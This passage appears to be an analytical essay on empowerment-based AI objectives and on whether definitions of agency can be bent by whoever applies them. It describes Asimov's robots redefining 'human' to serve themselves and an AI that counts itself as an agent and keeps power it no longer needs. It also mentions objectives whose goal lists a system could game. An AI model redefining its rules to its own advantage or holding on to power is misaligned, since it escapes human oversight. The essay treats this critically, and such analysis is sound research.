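# Who counts as an agent: can the definition of agency be bent to serve whoever applies it?

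## What does it mean for an AI to empower others, and who might count?

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), empowerment is a being's capacity to bring about a range of outcomes. Some researchers propose AI systems that aim to increase others' empowerment instead of guessing what others want and delivering it. Such a system needs a way to determine who the others are. Most proposals name a single user or humans in general. A broader version would have the AI empower all agents, where an agent is any system that acts on its surroundings to pursue goals.

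One reason for a wider rule, about "agents" rather than "humans", is that whoever applies a rule about humans may redefine the word to exclude certain people. But "agent" needs a definition too, and that definition may be no harder to bend. The debate has no founding text. It draws on information theory, AI safety research and moral philosophy, and readers have to reconstruct parts of the argument themselves.

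### Empowerment as a number

The technical measure dates from 2005. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a way to rank situations for any creature, without a designer having to write a separate goal for each one. More sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, and more money gives a person more options. Counting the available actions does not measure these options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. The researchers therefore turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines.

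The idea is to treat an agent's actions as a signal that it sends into the world, and its later sensor readings as the signal that comes back. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that the reading S carries, on average, about the action A. That number depends on how often the agent picks each action, so the definition takes the best case:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions

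Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. For an agent that looks several steps ahead, A is a sequence of actions and S is the reading after the last one.

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, and each door always leads to its own courtyard. If she picks a door at equal odds, the courtyard she then sees identifies the door she took, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable states amounts to log₂ N bits. If two of the doors open on the same courtyard, she has three distinct outcomes and about 1.58 bits. If each door instead leads to its own courtyard only half the time, and otherwise to one of the four at random, her empowerment drops to about 0.45 bits. If the doors are entirely random, it is zero, although she may still end up in any of the four courtyards.

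She keeps her 2 bits even if she takes the same door every day, because empowerment concerns what an agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani also stress this in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013). The original version counts only effects that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your score if you never perceive the result. Later authors often measure the agent's effect on the future state of the world instead of on its sensor reading. Jacob Cannell prefers that version in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), partly because a mirror would otherwise count as a great source of power.

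### Counting attainable goals

This formula contains no goals, so it can reward influence that is of no use to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three time steps. An assistant can either unlock the moves that lead to the goals, or block those moves and unlock a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the useful moves, she can attain any of the four goals for certain, but the score is only about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximises channel capacity gives her the switches.

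Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from goals instead. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), describes the measure as basically how many goals a human can achieve. The goals are a broad family of conditions that a person might want the world to satisfy. For each goal, the AI estimates the chance that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. It uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of one another. The AI then raises each chance to a power greater than one, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2.

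Raising the chances to a power favours reliable options over unlikely ones. With a power of 2, two goals that are certain to be attained contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals with a 50% chance each contribute 4 × (½)² = 1. When a person can attain any of k goals for sure, her power is log₂ k bits. The woman in the hall therefore has 2 bits again, provided that reaching each courtyard is one of her possible goals. A system that maximises channel capacity offers as many options as it can, whereas Heitzig and Potham's system stops adding options once the person starts to choose badly among them.

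The drawback is that somebody has to supply the family of goals and the model of behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate choices of these could lead to wishful thinking, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention companion work on how a system pursuing such an objective can game the choice of goals. The list of beings whose power the system measures is the same kind of input.

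### Agency, sentience and moral status

Arguments about who belongs on that list tend to run together three properties that can come apart.

Whether a system is an agent depends on what it does. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. A 2023 definition excludes thermostats because it requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Some philosophers also require beliefs and desires, and others emphasise the ability to reflect on one's own desires. There are also formal measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuit of some goal explains a system's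 behaviour.

A being is conscious if it has experiences, and sentient if some of those experiences feel good or bad to it. It has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake.

Researchers disagree about how the three connect. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for the kind of moral status that calls for our consideration. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) instead adopt the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person as someone with a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling, so an AI system with no inner life could in principle be a person, though they do not believe that any current system is one. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports a similar controversy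 in law over whether sentience without moral agency, or moral agency without sentience, is enough for personhood. A thermostat would not qualify under any of these views. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that minimal agency does not necessarily confer moral status, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's two capacities require much more than minimal agency.

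Empowerment proposals still depend on agency, because empowerment is calculated from actions and their effects. Neither formula has a term for feeling. A chess program has an empowerment score whether or not it feels anything, while a fully paralysed patient in pain has a strong moral claim but a score near zero. That low score is a reason to help the patient if he is already among those the AI is meant to empower, but it may exclude him if beings qualify by how much they can do.

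A designer could avoid this by first deciding which beings count by their moral status, and only then measuring empowerment. A plain rule to empower all agents skips the first step, so who counts morally depends on how agency is defined.

### Who might be on the list

An objective's counted set is the set of beings whose empowerment it takes into account. The smallest counted set has one member. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant whose objective includes only its user. The assistant fills in predictable stretches of text so that she can focus on the decisions that matter, and it does not try to infer her goal.

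In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study how an assistant that empowers one person can affect others. They built small simulated grids in which a user and a bystander walk to their own targets while an assistant moves boxes. They trained the assistant on the user's empowerment alone and compared it with one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of the test layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, could not pull them back, and stayed on the target for the rest of the episode.

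In a preliminary experiment, the researchers then trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts in which the user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. The user received less reward as a result. These are toy worlds, and the bystander follows a fixed routine, whereas a real one might resist. Still, changing only whose empowerment counted, and not how it was measured, turned many of the bystander's losses into gains.

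Heitzig and Potham count all the humans in the AI's model of the world and combine their scores in a formula that favours those with the least power. They expect that in very large settings "the identification of who counts as human" will become an issue, but they don't discuss it further.

The widest set includes every agent. Cannell asks whether an AI of this sort would work for animals, aliens, dead humans or fictional beings, and answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly it recognises agency. He adds that wider conceptions of agency are probably more robust in the long term. The claim is interesting, but he gives it one sentence and little argument. Klyubin and colleagues designed their 2005 measure for any animal or human and any set of sensors and limbs. That breadth doesn't support empowering every agent, because they did not propose that anyone should empower everything it can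 measure.

Once the counted set is wider than a list of names, someone has to apply a rule for admission, and there are three main kinds:

- Under a sharp cutoff, a being counts fully above some threshold and not at all below it, as in Rawls's demand that equal citizens have the two moral capacities to a "requisite minimum degree".
- Under a graded weight, a being counts in proportion to its measured degree of agency, perhaps on scales like those that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose, for purposes of governance, for an AI agent's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.
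- A multi-indicator criterion decides from several separate signs of agency or sentience, for instance by admitting a being that meets the tests of most leading theories of consciousness.

### Five ways to game the classification

The classifying party is the person, institution or AI system that applies the rule, and it may benefit from the answer. Gaming means changing a classification for advantage without a corresponding change in what the classification is meant to track. An honest change of mind about what agency is does not count as gaming, even if it benefits the person who has it. A classifying party can game a classification in at least five ways.

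1. Rewrite the criterion. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar discuss, and advise against, adding a sentience requirement to Rawls's definition in order to keep AI systems from qualifying as persons. Someone sincerely convinced that persons must have feelings could make the same edit, so the edit alone proves nothing about motive.
2. Leave the criterion alone and apply it with bias. Suppose an inspector has to judge whether two software assistants pursue goals. Her employer's product tries again after a setback, and she writes down "persistence". A competitor's product does the same, and she writes down "programmed loop".
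3. Alter the being. Suppose a company wipes an assistant's long-term memory the evening before an inspection and restores it a week later. On a criterion that requires lasting commitments, the assistant fails on the day.
4. Withhold or shape the evidence. Here the company does nothing to the assistant, but hands the inspectors only those logs in which it lost track of its task.
5. Redraw the boundaries between beings. Cannell points out that the two hemispheres of a brain normally act as one agent but come apart in split-brain patients, and that companies are agents of a kind too. A firm with a thousand running copies of one program could present them as a thousand agents when there are benefits to share out, and as one agent when there are limits on what each may own.

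If the company permanently wipes the assistant's memory, the assistant has less of what the criterion tracks, so the inspectors who turn it away have classified it correctly. Strictly speaking, nobody has gamed the test, but the wipe itself injures the assistant, and an accurate test doesn't protect against that.

All five moves can exclude a being from the agents who count. One commenter on Cannell's essay describes a familiar human version: a person pained by someone else's helplessness can end the discomfort by helping him, by avoiding thinking about him, or by dehumanising him and no longer counting him among the agents worth caring about.

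The same moves can also get something counted as an agent. Suppose an AI divides time on a shared machine equally among three agents, all human. One of them then registers nine simple programs that do whatever he tells them. The AI now counts twelve agents, and he controls ten of the twelve shares. His portion has risen from a third to five-sixths, though the programs are no more agents than they were before he registered them.

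## Why count all agents instead of only humans?

The man with nine registered programs took advantage of a rule that let too much in. People who favour a wide rule worry more about the opposite fault, a rule that somebody can tighten until it leaves people out. Cannell's remark that wider conceptions of agency are probably more robust hints at their argument, which one can reconstruct like this:

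1. A narrow category such as "human" leaves many beings outside.
2. Whoever controls the definition of a narrow category can push more beings out.
3. A category that covers every agent leaves fewer places to push them.
4. A rule about all agents is therefore more stable than a rule about humans.

The first premise is partly factual. Animals fall outside "human", and so would any aliens or artificial minds, but whether it is wrong to leave them out is a moral question. The second premise is empirical, because it concerns what people who control a definition can get away with. The third looks like simple arithmetic, since a larger category leaves less outside it. But the conclusion also requires that a person whom somebody wants to exclude be harder to exclude under the wide rule, which is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the size of the category.

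Suppose a block of flats can open its gym either to the forty people named on the leases or to anyone who behaves responsibly. The second rule covers far more people, but it also makes it easier for a caretaker to turn away a tenant he dislikes, because he only has to call her irresponsible. A broad but vague category may therefore protect her less than a narrow, clearly defined one.

The argument works best for ordinary adults. A bigot can tell himself that a foreigner isn't really one of "us", but he will have trouble believing that she pursues no goals when she is arguing with him.

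### Robots that redefine "human"

Isaac Asimov explored this problem in fiction decades before anyone proposed empowerment as a goal for AI. The First of his Three Laws, introduced in 1942, forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and the Second requires it to obey human orders. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treats the stories as engineering thought experiments and points out that a robot's makers could define "human" by skin colour, height or accent.

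In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria build robots that recognise only those who speak with a Solarian accent as human. The robots can therefore attack visitors without breaking the First Law. This illustrates the second premise, because the Solarians keep the law and change only whom the word "human" covers. A rule about agents would have protected the visitors, but so would an honest definition of "human", which is the remedy other robots in the novel choose. They foresee "measureless destruction" if each robot has its own narrow definition, and they decide to count every member of the species *Homo sapiens* as human.

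Once the robots discover that humans can modify the laws through definitions, they begin to wonder whether they might modify the laws themselves, which Clarke calls the turning point. One of them later concludes that humanity as a whole matters more than any single human. This wider concern makes each individual less safe, because it would permit a robot to harm one person for the sake of the rest.

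In Asimov's short story "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots redefine "human being" to include themselves. A manufacturer wants to sell robots on Earth, where children and criminals might give them orders, so its director of research asks a robot called George Ten to work out whose orders deserve obedience. George Ten discusses the question with an earlier model, George Nine, and they decide to judge people by mind, character and knowledge, and to ignore bodily features such as skin colour or disability. When they apply this standard to each other, they ignore their metal bodies too. Since both are rational and well informed, they conclude that they are human beings, and more deserving of obedience than the others.

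The story is awkward for supporters of the wide rule because the two Georges widened the category. They dropped biology and kept abilities, much as a rule about agents does, and most readers would accept the first half of their reasoning. The manufacturer's mistake was to let the robots interpret a standard on which they would score highly, and replacing "human" with "agent" would not have corrected it.

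Replacing words with a formula does not settle who counts as human. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, observe that lawyers argue endlessly over what "harm" means and that Asimov's robots find loopholes. They propose that robots calculate empowerment, their own and their human partner's, instead of interpreting sentences. Such a formula can replace "injure" and "protect", which describe what happens to a being, but not "human being", because somebody has to pick out a being before a robot can calculate its empowerment. Cannell concedes in a reply to a commenter that one can compute a score for an output channel that no agent controls, and that the formula will treat it as if an agent did.

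### Cannell's proposal and other wide rules

Cannell's essay starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth and influence. An AI that increases a person's power therefore helps with her long-term goals without having to learn what they are. He also argues that a capable selfish AI would need to estimate its own future power and model other agents anyway. The essential difference between a selfish and an altruistic AI is then whose power it maximises.

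As early evidence, he cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in a simple grid world. Their assistant opened a door for another agent without knowing what that agent wanted, and moved aside when this let the agent reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When the assistant planned fewer steps ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because entering a confined space looked like a loss of options. The experiment supports the idea that an assistant can help an agent without knowing its goals, but the researchers had told the assistant whom to help.

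Cannell gives further reasons for an AI to help a broad group. Some people already care about animals, plants, fictional beings and the earth, so wide concern is at least possible. Also, an AI that empowers only specific humans may seek to end reproduction. But he says this danger fades if the AI empowers humanity in general, so it isn't a reason to include non-humans.

He also thinks agency is relatively easy to recognise. He mentions a formal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. Even if that is right, an AI could recognise an agent without knowing how to help it. One commenter has no idea how anybody would spend a trillion dollars to "empower" a pet turtle.

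Other forum writers have gone further. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023) proposes that an AI ask whether a choice really gives more options to the greatest number of beings. The AI's main aim would be a diversity of states across the universe, and empowering others would be the last of four layers, with earlier layers taking priority. The AI could then put the variety of an ecosystem ahead of an individual's power. A reply to the post, apparently by Cannell, suggests instead that an AI should empower "any/all external agency in the world", weighted roughly by the evidence for it.

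In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, Pumo wants to maximise choice for all agents, whether or not they feel anything. On this view, factory farming violates animals' autonomy and would be wrong even if the animals were bred to feel no pain. Pumo takes the first premise of the robustness argument very seriously, but calls the essay extremely speculative in its introduction.

But Pumo does not treat all agents alike. Other things being equal, the more intelligent of two beings takes priority in an emergency, and a being that is easy to copy matters less than one that isn't. An agent whose goals would destroy everyone else's choices can be worth less than a rock. Whoever applies these distinctions could use any of them to lower a being's standing without denying that it is an agent. For example, a government that wanted to silence its critics could call them a threat to everyone else's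 choices. The third premise omits this risk because it covers only exclusion from the category of agents.

A rule could forbid such ranking. Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom of anonymity for humans, so their total depends only on how much power people have, not on who they are. An all-agents rule could adopt the same axiom, but then a chess program would count as much as a person with the same power score. Supporters of the all-agents rule therefore have to either rank agents, which somebody can abuse, or weigh them by power alone, which few supporters would want.

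### A line drawn by descent

The best defence of counting only humans is that the abuses came from loose definitions of "human" and that a strict one would prevent them. For example, the rule could require an AI to count every living being with human parents. A laboratory can test a blood sample for human ancestry, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. No borderline species are alive today, because our closest living relatives, the chimpanzees, split from our line millions of years ago and everything in between has died out.

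Descent is also hard to fake. Tests of agency rely heavily on behaviour, so a program that imitates a person's speech could pass one, but it would still fail a test of ancestry. In an early Asimov story that Clarke discusses, a robot runs for public office, and a rival cannot prove from its behaviour alone that it is a robot, because the Laws of Robotics make it act like a good human being.

Most importantly, human descent doesn't depend on ability. A newborn, a woman under anaesthetic and a man with advanced dementia all have human parents. But one of the definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected requires an agent to act consistently towards goals over an extended period. Under that definition, the newborn may not qualify and the man with dementia may stop qualifying. A rule that counts all agents is therefore least reliable for the people least able to defend themselves.

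A checkable rule makes cheating easier to spot. An official who wants to exclude someone has to lie about a result that others can verify or change the rule openly, whereas under a vague criterion he can call the exclusion a matter of judgement. But people can still ignore a checkable rule. The visitors to Solaria would have passed any genetic test, but nobody had instructed the robots to use one. And people who persecute others have usually known that their victims had human parents.

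A deeper objection is that having human parents is a good marker of who matters but a poor explanation of why. If a visitor from another planet could suffer, plan and hold a conversation, her lack of human ancestors would be a poor reason to ignore her. A defender can answer that a rule for a machine serves a different purpose from a moral theory. A speed limit of 50 is useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51. A list of humans also suits Heitzig and Potham's aim of preventing AI from disempowering humans and managing the balance of power between the two. But this answer still leaves animals with only the protection that humans choose to give them, so it accepts the problem that the first premise describes without reducing it.

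### Embryos, uploads and altered humans

A frozen embryo has human parents, so the strict rule seems to count it. To exclude it, somebody has to add a starting point, such as implantation or birth, and a DNA test cannot settle that choice. The choice would matter a great deal to an empowerment-maximising AI. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, each person adds 2^(−ξI) to a sum that the AI tries to keep small, where I is the person's power in bits and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours the weak. With ξ = 1, an adult with 2 bits of power adds ¼, while an embryo with 0 bits would add 1. A thousand frozen embryos would therefore add as much to the sum as four thousand such adults, and the AI would have a strong reason to get the embryos carried to term. Heitzig and Potham do not propose counting embryos, but the word "human" on its own doesn't exclude them.

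Uploads, human minds that run as programs on a computer, cause the opposite difficulty. Cannell expects that a truly altruistic AI would probably support uploading. Suppose a woman uploads her mind and gives up her body. If the rule covers only living bodies with human parents, she no longer counts, so anyone who wants her excluded could persuade her to upload. If the rule also covers uploads, a blood test can't establish who counts. Inspectors have to verify that the program came from her brain, and its owner can run a thousand copies. One commenter on Cannell's essay is unsure whether uploaded people would "fully and properly count" without special hardware, and is uncomfortable with certain irreversible political steps until the question is settled. A rule that counts agents handles uploading better because the upload presumably still pursues the woman's goals, but the rule has the same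 problem with copies.

Altered humans are easier to classify, at least at first. Clarke asks whether pacemakers, dialysis machines and artificial limbs will gradually blur the difference between humans and robots. These devices make no difference under a rule about descent, because they don't change who a person's parents are, but heavy genetic alteration might. By the time of Asimov's *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the Solarians have turned themselves into hermaphrodites with an extra organ that powers their robots. They still descend from humans, but they no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*. "Descended from humans" and "member of the human species" apply to the same people today. If they ever apply to different people, whoever chooses between the two phrases will decide whether people like the Solarians count.

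The descent rule is therefore firm for nearly everyone already born and much less so for beings that technology may produce. One could combine the two rules and count every being that has human parents or is an agent. Nobody could then exclude an infant by bending the definition of agency, and animals and uploads could still qualify as agents. But the combined rule would not keep unwanted agents out.

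### What else a rule about agents lets in

Counting all agents most obviously adds the AI itself. It acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, so a definition loose enough to include turtles will almost certainly include it. This undermines the central distinction in Cannell's proposal, which separates altruistic AIs from selfish ones by whose power they maximise. An AI that counts itself among "all agents" is partly selfish by design. Even an altruistic AI, he says, would at first seek power for itself so that it could help others later, and observers would struggle to tell the two kinds apart by their words or deeds. If the AI's own power is also one of its goals, it has a reason to keep that power after it no longer needs it to help others.

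The word "external" in the reply about empowering all external agency seems meant to stop the AI from counting itself. But it excludes the AI because the AI applies the rule, not because it lacks agency, so the rule no longer covers every agent. "External" also needs a definition. A copy of the AI on another company's server is external in one sense, yet Cannell argues that two agents with the same goals and the same model of the world would differ no more than the two halves of a brain. An AI that treated its copies as separate others could empower them and still claim to be altruistic.

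Corporations count too, since Cannell regards organisations as forms of agents. If an AI counts both a company and its ten thousand employees, it counts much of the same activity twice, and it may have to weigh a worker's freedom to resign against the company's ability to keep her. If it counts only the company, it leaves out the workers. If it counts only the workers, it needs a reason to leave out a group that pursues goals, since each worker is also a group of cells.

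Heitzig and Potham's method of adding up power would reduce part of this problem. They require that adding a member with unlimited power leave the total unchanged, so a dominant AI or a giant corporation would have little influence on the sum. A weak program would have far more influence, because the formula gives more weight to weaker members, and weak programs are easy to make.

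## Does counting all agents only move the dispute into the definition of agency?

Whether a weak program, a corporation or the AI itself counts depends on what "agent" means, so a critic of the wide rule can turn its supporters' argument against them. The supporters distrust "human" because whoever applies the word can pick the reading that leaves out an inconvenient person. If "agent" allows as many readings, replacing "human" with "agent" moves the dispute to the definition of "agent" and makes nobody safer. This relocation objection is a reconstruction, but most of its material comes from research on measuring agency.

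Even if people can easily abuse a rule that counts all agents, it still has one advantage over a rule that counts only humans. A chimpanzee has at least some chance of being counted, however loosely agency is defined, whereas the human rule excludes it from the start.

### Four choices behind a finding of agency

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can tell whether a system is an agent without first making a set of choices, called a reference frame. The paper divides a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what it senses. An agent must meet all four, so somebody who wants to exclude a being only has to show that it fails one.

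Suppose an AI manages a public aquarium under a rule to empower every agent in the building. At night an octopus lifts the lid of its tank, climbs into the tank next door and eats the crabs. If the octopus counts as an agent, the AI will spend money to give it more space and more to do, so the owner would prefer that it didn't count as one.

The owner can start by choosing where to draw the agent's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world. Abel and colleagues add that a learning program's boundary can be drawn around the whole neural network or only around its last few layers, and that important quantities change with the choice. The owner draws the boundary around the whole tank, so that pump, heater and octopus form one system that takes in food and electricity and gives out warm water. The octopus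 is now a component, and the AI can empower "the tank" by buying a better heater.

The owner can also dispute that the octopus is the source of the action. A wall hit by a wrecking ball moves, but the movement doesn't originate in the wall, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Kenton and colleagues have a method for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, and they note that the result depends on which variables the diagram includes. The owner's diagram includes only whether the keeper has dimmed the lights and whether the lid is open. The lid opens after the lights go down, so the keeper appears to be the source and the octopus is left out.

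Goals are harder to deny, because any system with outputs behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat stuck at 20° can pass for a device whose goal is 20°, and a rock for one whose goal is to roll downhill. But researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that any behaviour is also consistent with wanting nothing, because if every outcome is worth exactly zero, every action is as good as any other. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and the owner can pick one that suits him. He can then say that the octopus wants nothing and that some of its movements just happen to catch a crab.

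The last condition is adaptivity. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A creature that always responds to the same situation in the same way is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if the rule connecting situations to responses has to change. The owner films the octopus for a week, finds that it opens the lid when hungry and stays put when fed, and reports that it follows a fixed rule.

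The same four moves work against the owner. He eats when he is hungry, and one can draw a boundary around his company and call him a component of it. If he applied his frames to everyone, he wouldn't count as an agent either. He therefore has to apply them only to the octopus, and a critic can point to the double standard.

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish enough to support the relocation objection. They offer no formal proof, and they claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers about the source of action. It doesn't follow that every being has a plausible frame that excludes it, since a diagram of the aquarium that leaves out the crabs, for example, isn't very plausible.

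The same slack also allows more things to count as agents. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to any input. The observer invents an environment that the system might believe it is in, and an event that counts as success. If the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of success in that environment, the observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to it. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, for example because success is certain whatever the system does. Most systems have many. They regard this as a strength, since they treat agency as a perspective that an observer may adopt. It would be a serious weakness in a rule for dividing resources, because the man with nine registered programs could attribute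 a goal to each.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

A formula might leave less room for such choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may credit a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Its main example is a mouse that stands between two squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before going left or right. The calculation has four steps.

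1. Draw a causal model with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Label the mouse's move as the decision and the cheese as the target, and propose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Work out how a mouse with that utility function would behave at every level of skill. For each average utility it could attain, take the most random behaviour that attains it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. In this example, the mouse goes towards the cheese with some probability p.
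4. Find the value of p that best predicts the real mouse, and measure how much better it predicts than a coin toss.

In symbols, with logarithms to base 2 so that the answer comes out in bits:

goal-directedness = the maximum over p of the average of [log₂ (probability the model gave to the actual move) − log₂ (1 / number of possible moves)]

If the mouse takes the cheese side 90% of the time, the best prediction is p = 0.9, and the average logarithm is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. A coin toss gives log₂ ½ = −1, so the mouse scores the difference, about 0.53 bits. A mouse that never misses the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because the formula measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour is accidental, and consistent avoidance is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent pursuit.

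All this assumes that the person running the test has guessed what the mouse wants. Suppose he tests only whether it wants to be on the left-hand square. The cheese is on the left half the time, so the mouse ends up there half the time, and no preference for left or right predicts its moves better than a coin. It scores zero. Now compare it with a clockwork mouse that always turns left:

| | Tested for wanting the cheese | Tested for wanting the left-hand square |
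|---|---|---|
| Living mouse (90% accurate) | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Clockwork mouse (always left) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The arithmetic is correct in all four cells, and whoever chooses the column decides which mouse looks like an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues offer a partial remedy for cases where nobody knows what a system wants, which is to test a whole family of utility functions and keep the highest score. Adding a function to the family can raise the score but never lower it, so if an interested party leaves out what the mouse wants, the mouse's defender can add it back. But if the family is very large, any system that behaves predictably, including the clockwork mouse, gets the maximum score for "wanting" to do exactly what it does. To exclude the clockwork mouse, somebody has to choose which variables may serve as targets.

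Whoever sets up the test also has a good deal of control over the score, because they control the environment. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to several, and the score for the true goal fell because more behaviours now succeeded by luck. In the mouse's case, putting cheese on both sides would reduce the score for wanting cheese to zero. Computing the measure also requires running different behaviours in the same environment, so recordings alone are not enough. Two almost identical systems can receive very different scores if a difference in their first move takes them into different surroundings.

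For these reasons, MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and they warn that a system may have goals even without such evidence. An AI that stopped counting the mouse as an agent because the mouse scored zero would be misusing their measure.

Even the formula is open to choice. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead whether a behaviour looks like a near-optimal way to earn sparse rewards, which come only in a few situations and so require planning. Their score divides the probability of the behaviour if it were derived from a sparse reward by its probability under a less demanding way of generating behaviour. The score favours agents that plan ahead, so a sheep that grazes wherever it stands might do badly on it but well on the first measure. A farmer could choose whichever measure gave the preferred result.

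### Wanting cheese and wanting cheddar

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example. Without cheese, every move is equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the verdict depends on whether the modeller describes this as two routes to one outcome or as the mouse having no influence.

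Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive because it makes every behaviour optimal, though they acknowledge that the formula gives zero when there is no cheese. For a rule about who counts, that zero is the greater danger. A prisoner who cannot reach anything she wants would also score zero, so a jailer could remove the evidence of her agency by removing her options. They mention a possible repair by Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate what a system can do and then ask how much of that ability it uses. This would help the prisoner only if somebody estimated her abilities fairly.

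Another objection is that whether something counts as an agent can depend on how finely its goal is described. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just a full stomach. An inspector who wants to deny that the mouse is an agent can say that a true cheese-seeker would prefer cheddar, then point out that this mouse eats whatever is there.

The measure also works poorly when several agents interact, because it treats one system as the decision-maker and everything else as its environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for an AI that empowers all agents, because most of the agents it meets will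 be interacting with others.

Looking inside the system might avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals can't be uniquely identified from a system's internals, since many different arrangements can produce the same behaviour. That is a broad conclusion to draw from raw weights alone. Xu and Rivera looked at activations, the signals inside a network while it runs, and could distinguish language models trained on sparse feedback from models trained on dense feedback, even on a new set of problems. But they were detecting a style of training rather than a particular goal.

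Under ideal conditions, an observer can identify a system's goal from its behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the observer must see everything and be free to design new environments, and the system must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly into those environments. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, and people don't meet them either.

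### Agency as a property of the system

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on the observer's perspective, and instead looks for agency in how a system processes information. It sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but follow a fixed rule. Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own past activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

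The researchers tested for this by simulating a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received, and a modified version that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each one a wave of rising frequency and measured, in short time windows, how strongly the output followed the input. This measurement settled at a constant value for the ordinary memristor but kept changing for the modified one.

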